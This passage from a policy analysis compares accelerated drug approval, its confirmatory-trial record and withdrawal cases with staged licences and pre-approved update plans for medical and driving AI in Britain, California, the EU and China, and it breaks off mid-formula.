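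After accelerated approval, the company must complete a *confirmatory trial*. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval, though it usually asks the company to give up the approval voluntarily. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a company may lose approval for one use and keep selling the drug for others.

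The European Union has had a similar scheme, the conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. It covers medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and public health emergencies. The medicine must meet an unmet need, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine at once must outweigh the risk of knowing less about it. The main difference is that a European authorisation expires unless it is renewed every year (IntuitionLabs, *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*, 2026), while an American one continues until the company or the FDA ends it.

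Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, went through both systems. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016. The confirmatory trial failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, and European authorities revoked the drug's authorisation in 2024. The FDA refused full approval the same year but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems and asked the maker to withdraw the drug, which the maker did that November. One case is not enough to show that annual renewal led Europe to act sooner, and renewals can become a formality. But a licence that expires unless it is renewed each year at least forces the regulator to make a decision, and it gives the company a reason to produce its evidence before the renewal date.

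### How many promises companies kept

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre had granted by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between 5 and 12 years late. The true share of late trials is probably higher, because these figures leave out trials that finished late and include many that were not yet due.

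The table shows what had happened to three overlapping groups of approvals. The first set of figures comes from IntuitionLabs, and the second from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The third comes from a study by Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, which the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) summarises in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

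| Approvals | Number | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2021 | 278 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

A company can complete its promised trial and have its drug converted to regular approval without showing that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu and Cliff's team looked for evidence of either benefit in the confirmatory trials of the 46 cancer drugs, all of which had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. They found it for 20 drugs, or 43%, although the FDA had converted 29. Of the 48 conversions the team examined from 2013 to 2023, the FDA based 40% on longer survival and 44% on a longer time before the disease got worse, which is itself often a surrogate. Most of the others were based on tumour shrinkage, and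 one drug was converted despite a negative trial. Seven of the 46 drugs still had trials running, and longer follow-up could reveal benefits that the first results missed.

Cliff warns that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then becomes harder to make the company finish other trials or to withdraw the drug.

Companies and the FDA have been withdrawing failed drugs faster, though the figures probably overstate the change. In Liu and Cliff's study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for the earliest approvals to 3.6 for the latest. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a longer comparison, in which it fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 in 2014–2024. A drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by the time Liu and Cliff's team did its study, so the recent averages leave out slower withdrawals that have not happened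 yet.

Patients who took these drugs early did live longer, on average. Naci and colleagues combined trial results with insurance data to estimate how early access affected patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them took cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and together they gained some 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 approvals added nothing and four shortened lives. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

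These results support giving evidence credit in cancer medicine, provided someone is willing to pay. They also show that a scheme can succeed on average even if most of its drugs do little, because a few very good ones make up for the rest. A regulator licensing two or three AI systems could not count on the same averaging.

### Why the studies run late

Some confirmatory trials are late because companies start them late. IntuitionLabs reports that when companies waited until after approval to start these trials, they took a median of 18.5 months to begin. Recruiting is harder by then because patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive the older treatment if their doctor can prescribe the new one.

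Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, is an extreme case of delay. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began using it in standard care, which made it harder to find patients for a trial. In 2019 the drug passed to another company. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the trial is now due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

A company that suspects its drug will fail also has a strong financial reason to delay the trial. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs whose trials were late, an average of more than $250 million per drug per year. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, quotes researchers who found that drug makers face few consequences for delay. Some insurers have responded by imposing their own conditions. Independence Blue Cross, in Pennsylvania, announced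 that it would not cover drugs under accelerated approval for their first 18 months, which limits spending on drugs that fail but also denies patients the ones that work.

### Makena and aducanumab

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The confirmatory study, Trial 003, did not show that the drug reduced deaths or serious complications among newborns. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the approval did not end until April 6, 2023, 30 months later.

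The long dispute over withdrawing Makena drew most of the criticism but took up only about a fifth of the drug's time on the market. For the first nine years, the FDA either did not have the trial result or had not acted on it. A faster withdrawal procedure would have shortened only the dispute, while an earlier trial could have saved several years.

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Many researchers believe these deposits contribute to the disease. The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval because the evidence that the drug slowed mental decline was too weak. On June 7, 2021, the agency instead granted accelerated approval, using amyloid clearance as the surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare restricted its coverage of this whole class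 of drugs.

This was an unusual use of an evidence credit. Regulators normally accept a surrogate because the outcome that matters takes too long to measure. Here the FDA turned to the surrogate after Biogen had measured that outcome, with disappointing results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list using a surrogate as a "salvage option" among the signs that an approval will go badly. The surrogate, amyloid clearance, was also doubtful. Drugs in eight large trial programmes had cleared amyloid, but only two of those drugs showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

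In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial it had promised, citing its business priorities. The approval formally ended that November. Nobody found out whether the drug worked, which the trial was supposed to establish.

By contrast, a similar drug, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July. The evidence was missing for only six months because the confirmatory trial was nearly complete before the first decision.

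### What the 2022 reform changed

The controversy over aducanumab led Congress to reform accelerated approval in December 2022. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or by a set date afterwards. It also gives the agency a faster way to withdraw approval and requires companies to report on their trials about every six months instead of yearly. According to RAPS, the FDA said in later draft guidance that it would set conditions such as enrolment targets no later than the day of approval, and would refuse accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible.

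A second draft, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), requires an "underway" trial to have a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and at least some enrolled patients. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) points out that the draft leaves room for exceptions, since the agency only "generally intends" to apply the requirement. The FDA has already been flexible for very rare diseases. In September 2025 it approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living Americans, although the company did not have to begin enrolling patients for its confirmatory trial until early 2026. The company had planned to fund that trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval.

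*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner if they had started them before approval. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of starting early, because a company with a strong drug has more reason to do so and will also get a clear result sooner. Cancer companies had already been starting these trials earlier before the law changed. The share of cancer approvals with a confirmatory trial under way rose from 63% in 1992–2013 to 85% in 2014–2024, according to IntuitionLabs.

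The evidence for faster withdrawal is more limited. Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. Avastin's took 11 months and Makena's took 30, both under the old rules. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, is the only case so far under the new rules. Its confirmatory trial found more deaths than with the comparison treatment, and it was off the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it.

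Most of the increase in withdrawals also began before the law. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer uses withdrawn from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since then. Many of the later withdrawals followed a review of failed trials that the FDA started in 2021 using powers it already had. Legal powers matter less if an agency is reluctant to use them, so a regulator's past conduct may be a better guide than the wording of its statute to whether it will withdraw a licence.

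The latest cases are mixed. In March 2026 the maker of the cancer drug Tazverik withdrew it after a committee monitoring its confirmatory trial noticed an excess of new blood cancers. In June a second confirmatory trial of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca failed to show longer survival, and by August the FDA had not announced a decision. Sarepta sells three related drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, under accelerated approval. The first, Exondys 51, has had that approval since 2016. Key FDA staff had thought a useful drug would need to restore a missing muscle protein to at least 10% of its normal level, and Exondys 51 restored less than 1%. A trial of the other two drugs missed its main goal in November 2025, and Sarepta responded that it would seek full approval for them.

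The inspector general returned to the subject in January 2025 with a review of 24 approvals. The review raised concerns about three drugs, Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. It did not find systemic problems, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), and the FDA rejected the inspector general's suggestion that an internal council should examine more applications. The scheme remains in regular use, and FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* counts 12 new approvals by early December of that year.

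### When withdrawal is uncertain

When enforcement is weak, a product should have to meet a higher standard at release. In the earlier example of a system that starts out worse than the baseline, release broke even at a 29% chance of improvement, assuming the regulator was certain to withdraw a failed system promptly.

Now suppose the regulator carries out a promised withdrawal only half the time. A failed system then causes 340 harms on average, halfway between the 320 with prompt withdrawal and the 360 without it. An improving system still causes 250, compared with 300 if there is no release, so the break-even point is

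250p + 340(1 − p) = 300

which gives p = 40/90, or 44%. More generally, with w as the chance that the regulator withdraws a failed system on time, the chance of improvement needed is

p = (60 − 40w) / (110 − 40w)

| Chance that a failed system is withdrawn on time | Chance of improvement needed for release |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 55% |

A half chance of withdrawal does as much damage to the case for release as a certain withdrawal that comes 10 million uses late.

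The effect is larger for a product whose use is growing. Suppose the same system has 10 million uses in the first period, 20 million in the second and 40 million in the third. If withdrawal is certain, release breaks even at an 8% chance of improvement, because most people would use the improved version. If withdrawal happens half the time, the break-even chance rises to 27%. A company with a fast-growing product can make a tempting case for early release, but that case depends heavily on the regulator's willingness to shut down something popular.

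On a strict reading of Liu and Cliff's results, half is a plausible figure for the share of cancer drugs without a proven benefit that the FDA removes. Of the 46 drugs, 29 gained regular approval and only 20 showed that patients lived longer or better, so at least nine gained it without showing either. Ten others left the market. The FDA therefore removed at most 10 out of 19 drugs whose cases it had closed without such a benefit. This reading is strict because some of the nine may help patients in ways that the trials did not detect, and the FDA may have been right to keep them.

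A regulator should also estimate w from products that failed. The average for all products will be too high because companies with good news want to report it. Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer approvals with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to be converted or withdrawn, compared with 36 months for those without one. More patients therefore took the drugs that did not lengthen lives.

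The economists Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, whose paper appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 2022, work out when a regulator should approve a product and when it should withdraw one. In their model a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Let q be the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far. Tests before release cost money but harm nobody. After release, evidence arrives through use, and a bad product does harm in the meantime. The best policy has three thresholds:

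s ≤ z ≤ S

Testing stops and the product is abandoned if q falls to s. The regulator approves the product if q rises to S, and later withdraws it if q falls to z.

The withdrawal threshold is lower than the approval threshold, so a regulator can be right to keep a product on evidence that would not have been enough to approve it. Suppose a good product prevents ten harms a month and a bad one causes ten. If q, the probability that the product is good, is 50%, the expected effect is zero. Before release, the regulator should usually require a q well above 50% if further tests are cheap, because they can expose a bad product without hurting anyone. After release, it might keep the product at 45%, since another month of use could show that the product is good and the expected loss from waiting is small. Some of the patience that the FDA's critics complain about may therefore be reasonable. Keeping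 a product after a large trial has found that it does harm is much harder to justify on these grounds.

In the model, the decision cannot be left to the company because, without regulation, it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it releases the product at once and never withdraws it. Henry and colleagues find that liability for harm can correct this but may discourage companies from testing products whose benefits go mostly to other people. For such products, they recommend somewhat lower thresholds for both approval and withdrawal, to keep companies willing to experiment.

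All of this assumes that the regulator can withdraw a product at no cost as soon as q reaches z. An earlier draft of *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) also considers costly withdrawal. As the cost becomes prohibitive, the problem turns into the older one of an irreversible decision, in which all the learning has to happen before approval. A regulator that seldom withdraws anything is close to that position, whatever its legal powers, and should therefore ask for stronger proof.

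### How far the analogy with AI holds

Regulators can make a drug's use safer after approval. After patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the FDA restricted it to patients who still could. But the drug itself stays the same, and the confirmatory trial shows how good it was all along. Accelerated approval is therefore a precedent for evidence credit, but it does not directly support licensing a system that is worse than the baseline on the grounds that its maker expects to improve it. The model of Henry and colleagues has the same limit, because the product in it is good or bad from the start.

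Delay does more certain harm under an improvement credit than under conditional drug approval, because a drug may be helping patients while its trial is unfinished. At 100,000 scans a year, the scan-reading software would miss 100 more findings than radiologists every year until its maker fixed it, and a dispute as long as Makena's would add 250 missed findings.

An AI company that misses its target would also have a better excuse than a drug maker whose product fails its trial. The drug maker can dispute the trial but cannot promise to improve the molecule, whereas the AI company can say that its next version will meet the target, and it may be right. A regulator that accepts this argument once will find it hard to refuse the second time, and each extension lets the extra harm continue. The regulator therefore needs to state in advance whether the company loses its licence for missing the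 target despite an honest effort, or only for not making one. If the regulator gave the credit in exchange for a lower failure rate, effort alone should not be enough to keep the licence.

Some parts of enforcement are easier for AI than for drugs. A company can often switch off software everywhere within hours or return to an earlier version, while a hospital may have to find another treatment for each patient who was taking a withdrawn drug. Common failures also show up quickly in field data, so a regulator could check some promises in weeks. A company can also start the comparison before release, as the 2022 reform is meant to ensure for drugs. For example, hospitals could agree to introduce the scan software in a random order, so that those still waiting provide a fair comparison, which is no longer possible once every hospital has bought it.

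The restriction to serious illness with few alternatives is harder to carry over. It exists because these patients lose a great deal by waiting, and because the people who take the risk also stand to benefit. The closest AI cases are in places where people now get no service, or get it dangerously late. Suppose a rural hospital has no radiologist at night, and leaving scans until morning harms 30 of every 1,000 patients. Software that reads them immediately and misses 11 serious findings per 1,000 would probably be a large improvement, even if it never got better. The regulator would not need to give an improvement credit, but it might still have to give an evidence credit because the software may not have been tested on that hospital's scanners and patients. Software that looks for a rare disease no local doctor can diagnose could qualify on similar grounds.

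Most AI products would not qualify for accelerated approval. A robotaxi passenger in San Francisco can take a bus or a taxi with a driver instead. A blind person in a town without buses has a much stronger need, but the car would still expose pedestrians to risk, and they gain nothing from the journey. General-purpose models have a few users with urgent needs and many without, so one licence covering all uses would be far broader than accelerated approval allows. This is a difficulty for proposals to create an FDA for the most advanced models.

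A product with a narrow licence also has to stay within its licensed use. Liu and Cliff's team found that 63% of the drugs that gained regular approval did so for a different use from the original one, usually a broader one. Those companies had to ask the FDA first, but a hospital that has bought software for its night shift might leave it running during the day to save money, even though a radiologist who misses fewer findings is available then. If a regulator withdraws permission for a general-purpose model to give medical advice, patients can still ask it the same questions while it remains on sale for other purposes.

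## Staged licences and pre-approved updates for AI

Accelerated approval puts a drug on general sale and relies on the regulator to withdraw it if later evidence is unfavourable. An AI regulator can rely less on withdrawal if it controls how many people use a system and how its maker may change it. A *staged licence* first permits limited use under close supervision, then allows wider use as evidence comes in. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the regulator approves in advance which updates the maker may release and how the maker must test each one. Britain is considering staged licences for medical AI, California already uses them for driverless vehicles, and both American and European law provide for pre-approved changes.

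### Britain's proposed "L-plates" for medical AI

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise it on AI in healthcare. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026, including that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the "L-plates" that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new model would enter use under close supervision and tight guardrails, and would gain fuller authorisation after showing that it was safe and worked well in real care.

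The first users would be hospitals and clinics that can manage the extra risk. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, makers might work with healthcare providers that have shown enough "AI readiness". These providers would apply additional controls and help gather the evidence for full authorisation. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) of a Commission meeting in March define readiness as having the systems, infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely. Members discussed accrediting providers in tiers, though the chair stressed that this was an idea to prompt discussion, not a scheme under active development.

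Starting with well-prepared hospitals protects the first patients but gives weaker evidence about how safe the system will be for later ones. A teaching hospital with its own AI team may catch mistakes that a small hospital would miss. Haris Shuaib, whose company monitors AI in the National Health Service (NHS), said in response to the recommendations that performance can change once a system is in routine use. A later stage should therefore include some ordinary hospitals before the system becomes available to every hospital.

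### Whether a new model could be less safe, or only less proven

The comparison with learner drivers could support either an improvement credit or an evidence credit. Learners drive worse than qualified drivers and get better with practice, which suggests an improvement credit. But the MHRA describes the early stage as a chance for models to "demonstrate" their safety, which is more like a driving test. On that reading, a model would already have to be safe enough, even though the evidence for its safety was still incomplete.

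Most statements by the Commission and the government point to an evidence credit. According to the minutes, members wanted makers to remain fully responsible for showing that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patients' outcomes. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's chairs write that regulation should keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". The government describes early use as a period for the NHS to gather further evidence. But none of these statements specifies how safe a model must be on entry.

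Supervision makes the question harder, because software can be less safe than a doctor without making patients less safe. Suppose new scan-reading software misses 20 serious findings per 1,000 scans, twice as many as radiologists do. If a supervising radiologist catches 12 of the 20, 8 remain, fewer than the usual 10. If the radiologist catches only 8, 12 remain. The software could therefore enter use at twice the radiologists' miss rate without extra harm, as long as its supervisors catch at least half of its misses.

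Supervisors may not stay that alert. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. A regulator who relies on supervision would need to measure it, for example by recording the radiologist's reading before and after the software's answer appears. The same records would show how the software performs alone, which the regulator needs to know before allowing unsupervised use.

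The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, but committed only to "exploring" new pathways for staged authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to medical AI, and a 2027 consultation on which products count as medical devices and how to classify their risk. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The agency also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which makers, regulators and hospitals try out methods of regulation on real products. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after release.

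Reactions were mostly favourable, though many came from organisations that had contributed to the Commission's work. Its chair, the eye doctor Alastair Denniston, said he was "delighted" with the government's response (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). His deputy, Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, particularly welcomed the commitments to monitor AI in use and to give patients clear routes to redress (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, was more guarded, saying the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale needed. A staged licence depends on that capacity more than an ordinary licence does, because monitoring provides the evidence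 for moving to the next stage.

The Health Foundation also held workshops on AI regulation with 78 members of the public. Accuracy was their top priority, and they thought AI should not lead to worse care for any group. An improvement credit would be hard to reconcile with that principle if first-year patients count as a group. An evidence credit could satisfy it, as long as doubts about the software's safety do not mainly concern patients who are poorly represented in its training data.

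The government also has to decide who can move a model to the next stage and what happens if the required evidence never comes. A learner driver can put off the test and stay on L-plates for years. Keeping a model under supervision indefinitely might also be acceptable, if expensive, when the model is safe but unproven. But if a model entered use with a higher failure rate because its maker had promised to improve it, leaving it at that stage would let the extra harm continue indefinitely.

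### California's permits for driverless vehicles

California already licenses self-driving vehicles in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants a separate permit for each stage, from testing with a safety driver to commercial deployment, and sets a minimum mileage for each testing stage. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers.

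The mileage requirements test a company's experience more than its safety. If a light vehicle completes its 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the DMV can be 95% confident only that its injury crash rate is no more than about 60 times a human rate of one per million miles. For a heavy vehicle with 500,000 miles and no injury crashes, the limit is about six times that human rate. In the first phase, the record also partly reflects the work of the safety driver, who may have prevented crashes. The DMV therefore relies mostly on the company's safety case, and gives an evidence credit whose size depends on how much it trusts that case.

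The DMV's new rules extend reporting beyond crashes to events such as hard braking and vehicles getting stuck in the road, which are common enough to show trends in a small fleet. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. These notices are useful because the company does not decide which incidents to record, although officers see only a fraction of what the cars do.

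The department can suspend or revoke a permit if it finds that a company's vehicles are unsafe for the public or that the company misrepresented safety information. It gave both reasons when it suspended Cruise in 2023. It can also impose a narrower restriction, as when it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company keep operating on other streets. Partial restrictions make it easier for a regulator to act early, because it can respond to a problem without closing a popular service.

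The burden of proof shifts from the company to the DMV at deployment. During testing, a company cannot advance until it produces the required miles and a convincing safety case. After deployment, its service continues unless the DMV finds grounds to restrict it. This suits a system that has proved itself before deployment, but it would suit an improvement credit badly, because a company whose system failed to improve could continue operating without having to justify itself.

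### What a change control plan contains

A staged licence limits who uses a system, but the maker will usually want to update the system during each stage. In the United States, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

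British law does not yet formally provide for these plans, though the MHRA supports them. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how they might work in practice, where people from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators examined three real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the discussion. The findings are not MHRA policy, but they show where experienced people think the difficulties lie.

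One of the products was Dermosight, made by DeepX AI. It uses special cameras in pharmacies to photograph skin lesions that might be cancer, and helps a clinician decide which patients need further assessment. Delegates worried that British datasets contain too few pictures of darker skin. A model trained mainly on lighter skin may perform worse on darker skin, and its average accuracy might not show the difference.

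### One update, step by step

Suppose the maker of a similar tool wants to correct this weakness. Its plan allows engineers to retrain the same model on more pictures of darker skin taken with the same camera, but not to extend the tool to children or remove the clinician. The workshop's delegates thought that extending a tool from adults to children would probably require a new assessment, and that reducing human oversight was more likely than other changes to require one.

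The protocol sets out where the new pictures come from, how the engineers will retrain the model, and which results the retrained model must achieve on test pictures never used for training. The main danger identified in the impact assessment is that the tool might get worse on lighter skin. The engineers then retrain the model and run the old and new versions on the same test pictures.

| Test cases | Licensed version | Retrained version | Requirement |
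|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cancers on darker skin | 170 caught | 184 caught | At least 180 caught |
| 1,000 cancers on lighter skin | 950 caught | 948 caught | 95% confidence that the share caught has fallen by less than one percentage point |
| 4,000 harmless lesions | 800 flagged | 820 flagged | No more than 880 flagged |

On darker skin, the new version catches 20 cancers that the old one missed and misses 6 that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gain this large only about once in 200 tests. On lighter skin, the new version catches 10 cancers that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught. These results are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that any fall in the share caught is less than one percentage point.

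The update passes, so the maker can release it, document the results and tell users what has changed. If the new version had caught only 935 of the cancers on lighter skin, the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

Whether this update makes patients safer overall depends on how many of the cancers occur on lighter and darker skin. Skin cancer is much more common in people with lighter skin. Suppose they account for 980 of every 1,000 cancers the tool is used to check. If the new version performed as it did in testing, it would catch about 1.4 more cancers on darker skin than the old version and miss about 2 more on lighter skin. The plan would allow it to miss nearly 10 more on lighter skin than the old version. A regulator might reasonably accept a small loss in the larger group to help patients for whom the tool works worst. But the regulator makes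 that choice when it approves the pass marks, so the maker should show it these totals as well as the percentages.

After release, the maker has to check that the tool performs as well in pharmacies as it did in the test. False alarms are easy to count because a clinician examines each patient the tool flags. Missed cancers are much harder to count. Suppose 2% of lesions are cancerous, and the tool misses 5% of the cancers and clears four out of five harmless lesions. About 1.3 in every 1,000 cleared lesions will then be cancers. Dermatologists would have to recheck about 10,000 cleared lesions to find 13 missed cancers, or 25 if the miss rate had doubled. The workshop's delegates thought that a plan should not cover any change the maker cannot adequately monitor. That rule could exclude many updates aimed at rare failures.

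The plan must also specify when the maker has to return to an earlier version. Delegates pointed out that returning to a service without AI may be unrealistic, because staffing and ways of working change once people rely on a tool. A regulator that wants to be able to withdraw the tool therefore needs to make hospitals keep enough staff who can work without it, which reduces the savings that made it attractive.

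### How small updates can add up

If a plan compares each new version only with the one before, small losses can add up. Suppose a tool catches 95% of cancers on lighter skin, and each update lowers that rate by one percentage point. After five updates, it would catch 90% and miss twice as many cancers as it did at first. The workshop's delegates strongly agreed that plans must deal with cumulative change, but they were unsure when it should lead to a new assessment.

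The simplest protection is to compare every version with the one the regulator licensed. American law already requires a similar comparison for competing medical devices. Many companies gain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised, not a later version updated under the plan.

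A company can also pass a test by luck if it tries often enough. If a version with no real improvement has a 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass is about 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or an independent body should hold the test pictures. Someone also has to replace the pictures occasionally as patients and cameras change. Delegates noted that this changes the reference point for judging updates. Running the licensed version on the new pictures as well would keep the comparison fair.

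With a change control plan, the regulator approves the maker's test procedure in advance instead of judging each result. The maker decides whether an update has passed, and if the evidence is missing or disappointing, the existing version stays in use. That default is safer than the one in accelerated drug approval, where missing evidence leaves an unproven drug on sale. It is less safe when the existing version is getting worse, for example because pharmacies have bought new cameras. In that case, the plan should require the maker to restrict the tool's use until an update passes.

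### Plans for systems built on language models

Change control plans suit a narrow diagnostic tool better than a system built on a general-purpose language model. Another product at the workshop, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses such a model to summarise patients' notes. Its behaviour can change if someone alters the underlying model, the instructions it receives, the documents it can consult or its settings. Delegates thought a plan could probably cover small changes to the instructions, but that a switch to a different version of the underlying model would usually fall outside it.

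Pre-approval would be seriously limited if it did not cover replacing the underlying model. A small medical company often rents its model from a large developer, which may retire the old version within a year or two. A hospital product would then need a new assessment on a timetable set by a supplier that has no medical licence. The product's maker could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to keep the licensed version available for a fixed period. Delegates were also unsure how to deal with changes to an underlying model that are not clearly visible.

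Testing is harder too, because a language model can produce different summaries from the same notes. Testers must run each case repeatedly and measure how often the summary omits something important, invents something or misplaces emphasis. Developers can use a second AI model to mark the summaries, but delegates warned that it might miss the same things as the first. NHS clinicians review the summaries before using them, but delegates expected these reviews too to become less thorough as trust grows. They suggested watching for shorter reviews or less feedback, though clinicians might also review faster because they are busy or more experienced.

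The third product, Eye2Gene, analyses eye scans to help identify patients with inherited retinal disease. The disease is rare, and the genetic results needed to check the tool's answers can take a long time to arrive. A plan that requires hundreds of confirmed cases might therefore never permit an update. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, pool cases from several countries or leave the tool as it is. The best choice depends on how badly patients fare without the tool.

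### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach to planned change as the FDA but applies it to many more products. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software for medical diagnosis or for sorting job applications, a company must complete an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the company specified them and their effect on performance in the original assessment.

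The company must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data that shapes its later behaviour. The skin tool could easily develop one because patients whose lesions it clears usually go home without a biopsy, so a cancer it missed may be recorded as harmless. Retraining on those records would then teach the tool to repeat the mistake. Checking a random sample of cleared lesions by other means would help to break the loop, but it would cost money and subject some healthy people to unnecessary tests.

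After release, the company must follow a monitoring plan under the Act, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties do not create stages, because the company can sell the system as widely as it likes from the first day. An independent certification body decides whether a medical device passes, but companies can assess most other high-risk systems themselves. A certificate for AI in a medical device lasts at most five years, but a fast-growing system could reach millions of people before it expires.

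The Act's rules for testing in real conditions are closer to a staged licence. A company may test some high-risk systems on real people before completing the assessment, usually only with their informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and use of the system ends automatically if the company has not finished by then. These limits fit a tool that advises a recruiter much better than one that drives a car.

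None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical device makers must meanwhile follow the Medical Device Regulation.

### China's restrictions on testing with customers

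China has taken a stricter position on driver-assistance software, which helps a person drive but does not replace them. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using such a system shortly before it crashed. The following month, China's industry ministry told car makers that they would now need approval to test and improve these systems through remote updates to customers' cars, Reuters reported.

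The ministry still lets a company learn from failures, collect field data, develop a fix and test it on its own cars before asking for approval. But the company may not test an unapproved version on customers. The government decides whether an update goes ahead, without counting in its favour what it might achieve or reveal in use. Customers keep the old version until the update is approved.

This default protects customers from careless updates but can delay useful ones. If a fault causes one crash a week across a fleet and approval takes eight weeks, the delay leads to about eight crashes. A regulator could avoid most of this harm with a fast route for urgent safety fixes, if companies could not use it for new features. California's approach has the opposite weakness, because it lets a company learn on public roads but puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

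### The terms of a sound staged licence

None of these schemes includes every condition needed to make an improvement credit safe. The scan-reading software introduced at the start can illustrate a licence that includes them all. It misses 11 serious findings per 1,000 scans, compared with 10 for radiologists, and the company promises to reduce the software's misses to 6 within a year.

The licence first needs a cap on exposure, based on how much extra harm the regulator is willing to risk. If H is that amount, r the software's failure rate and b the baseline, the cap is

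x = H / (r − b)

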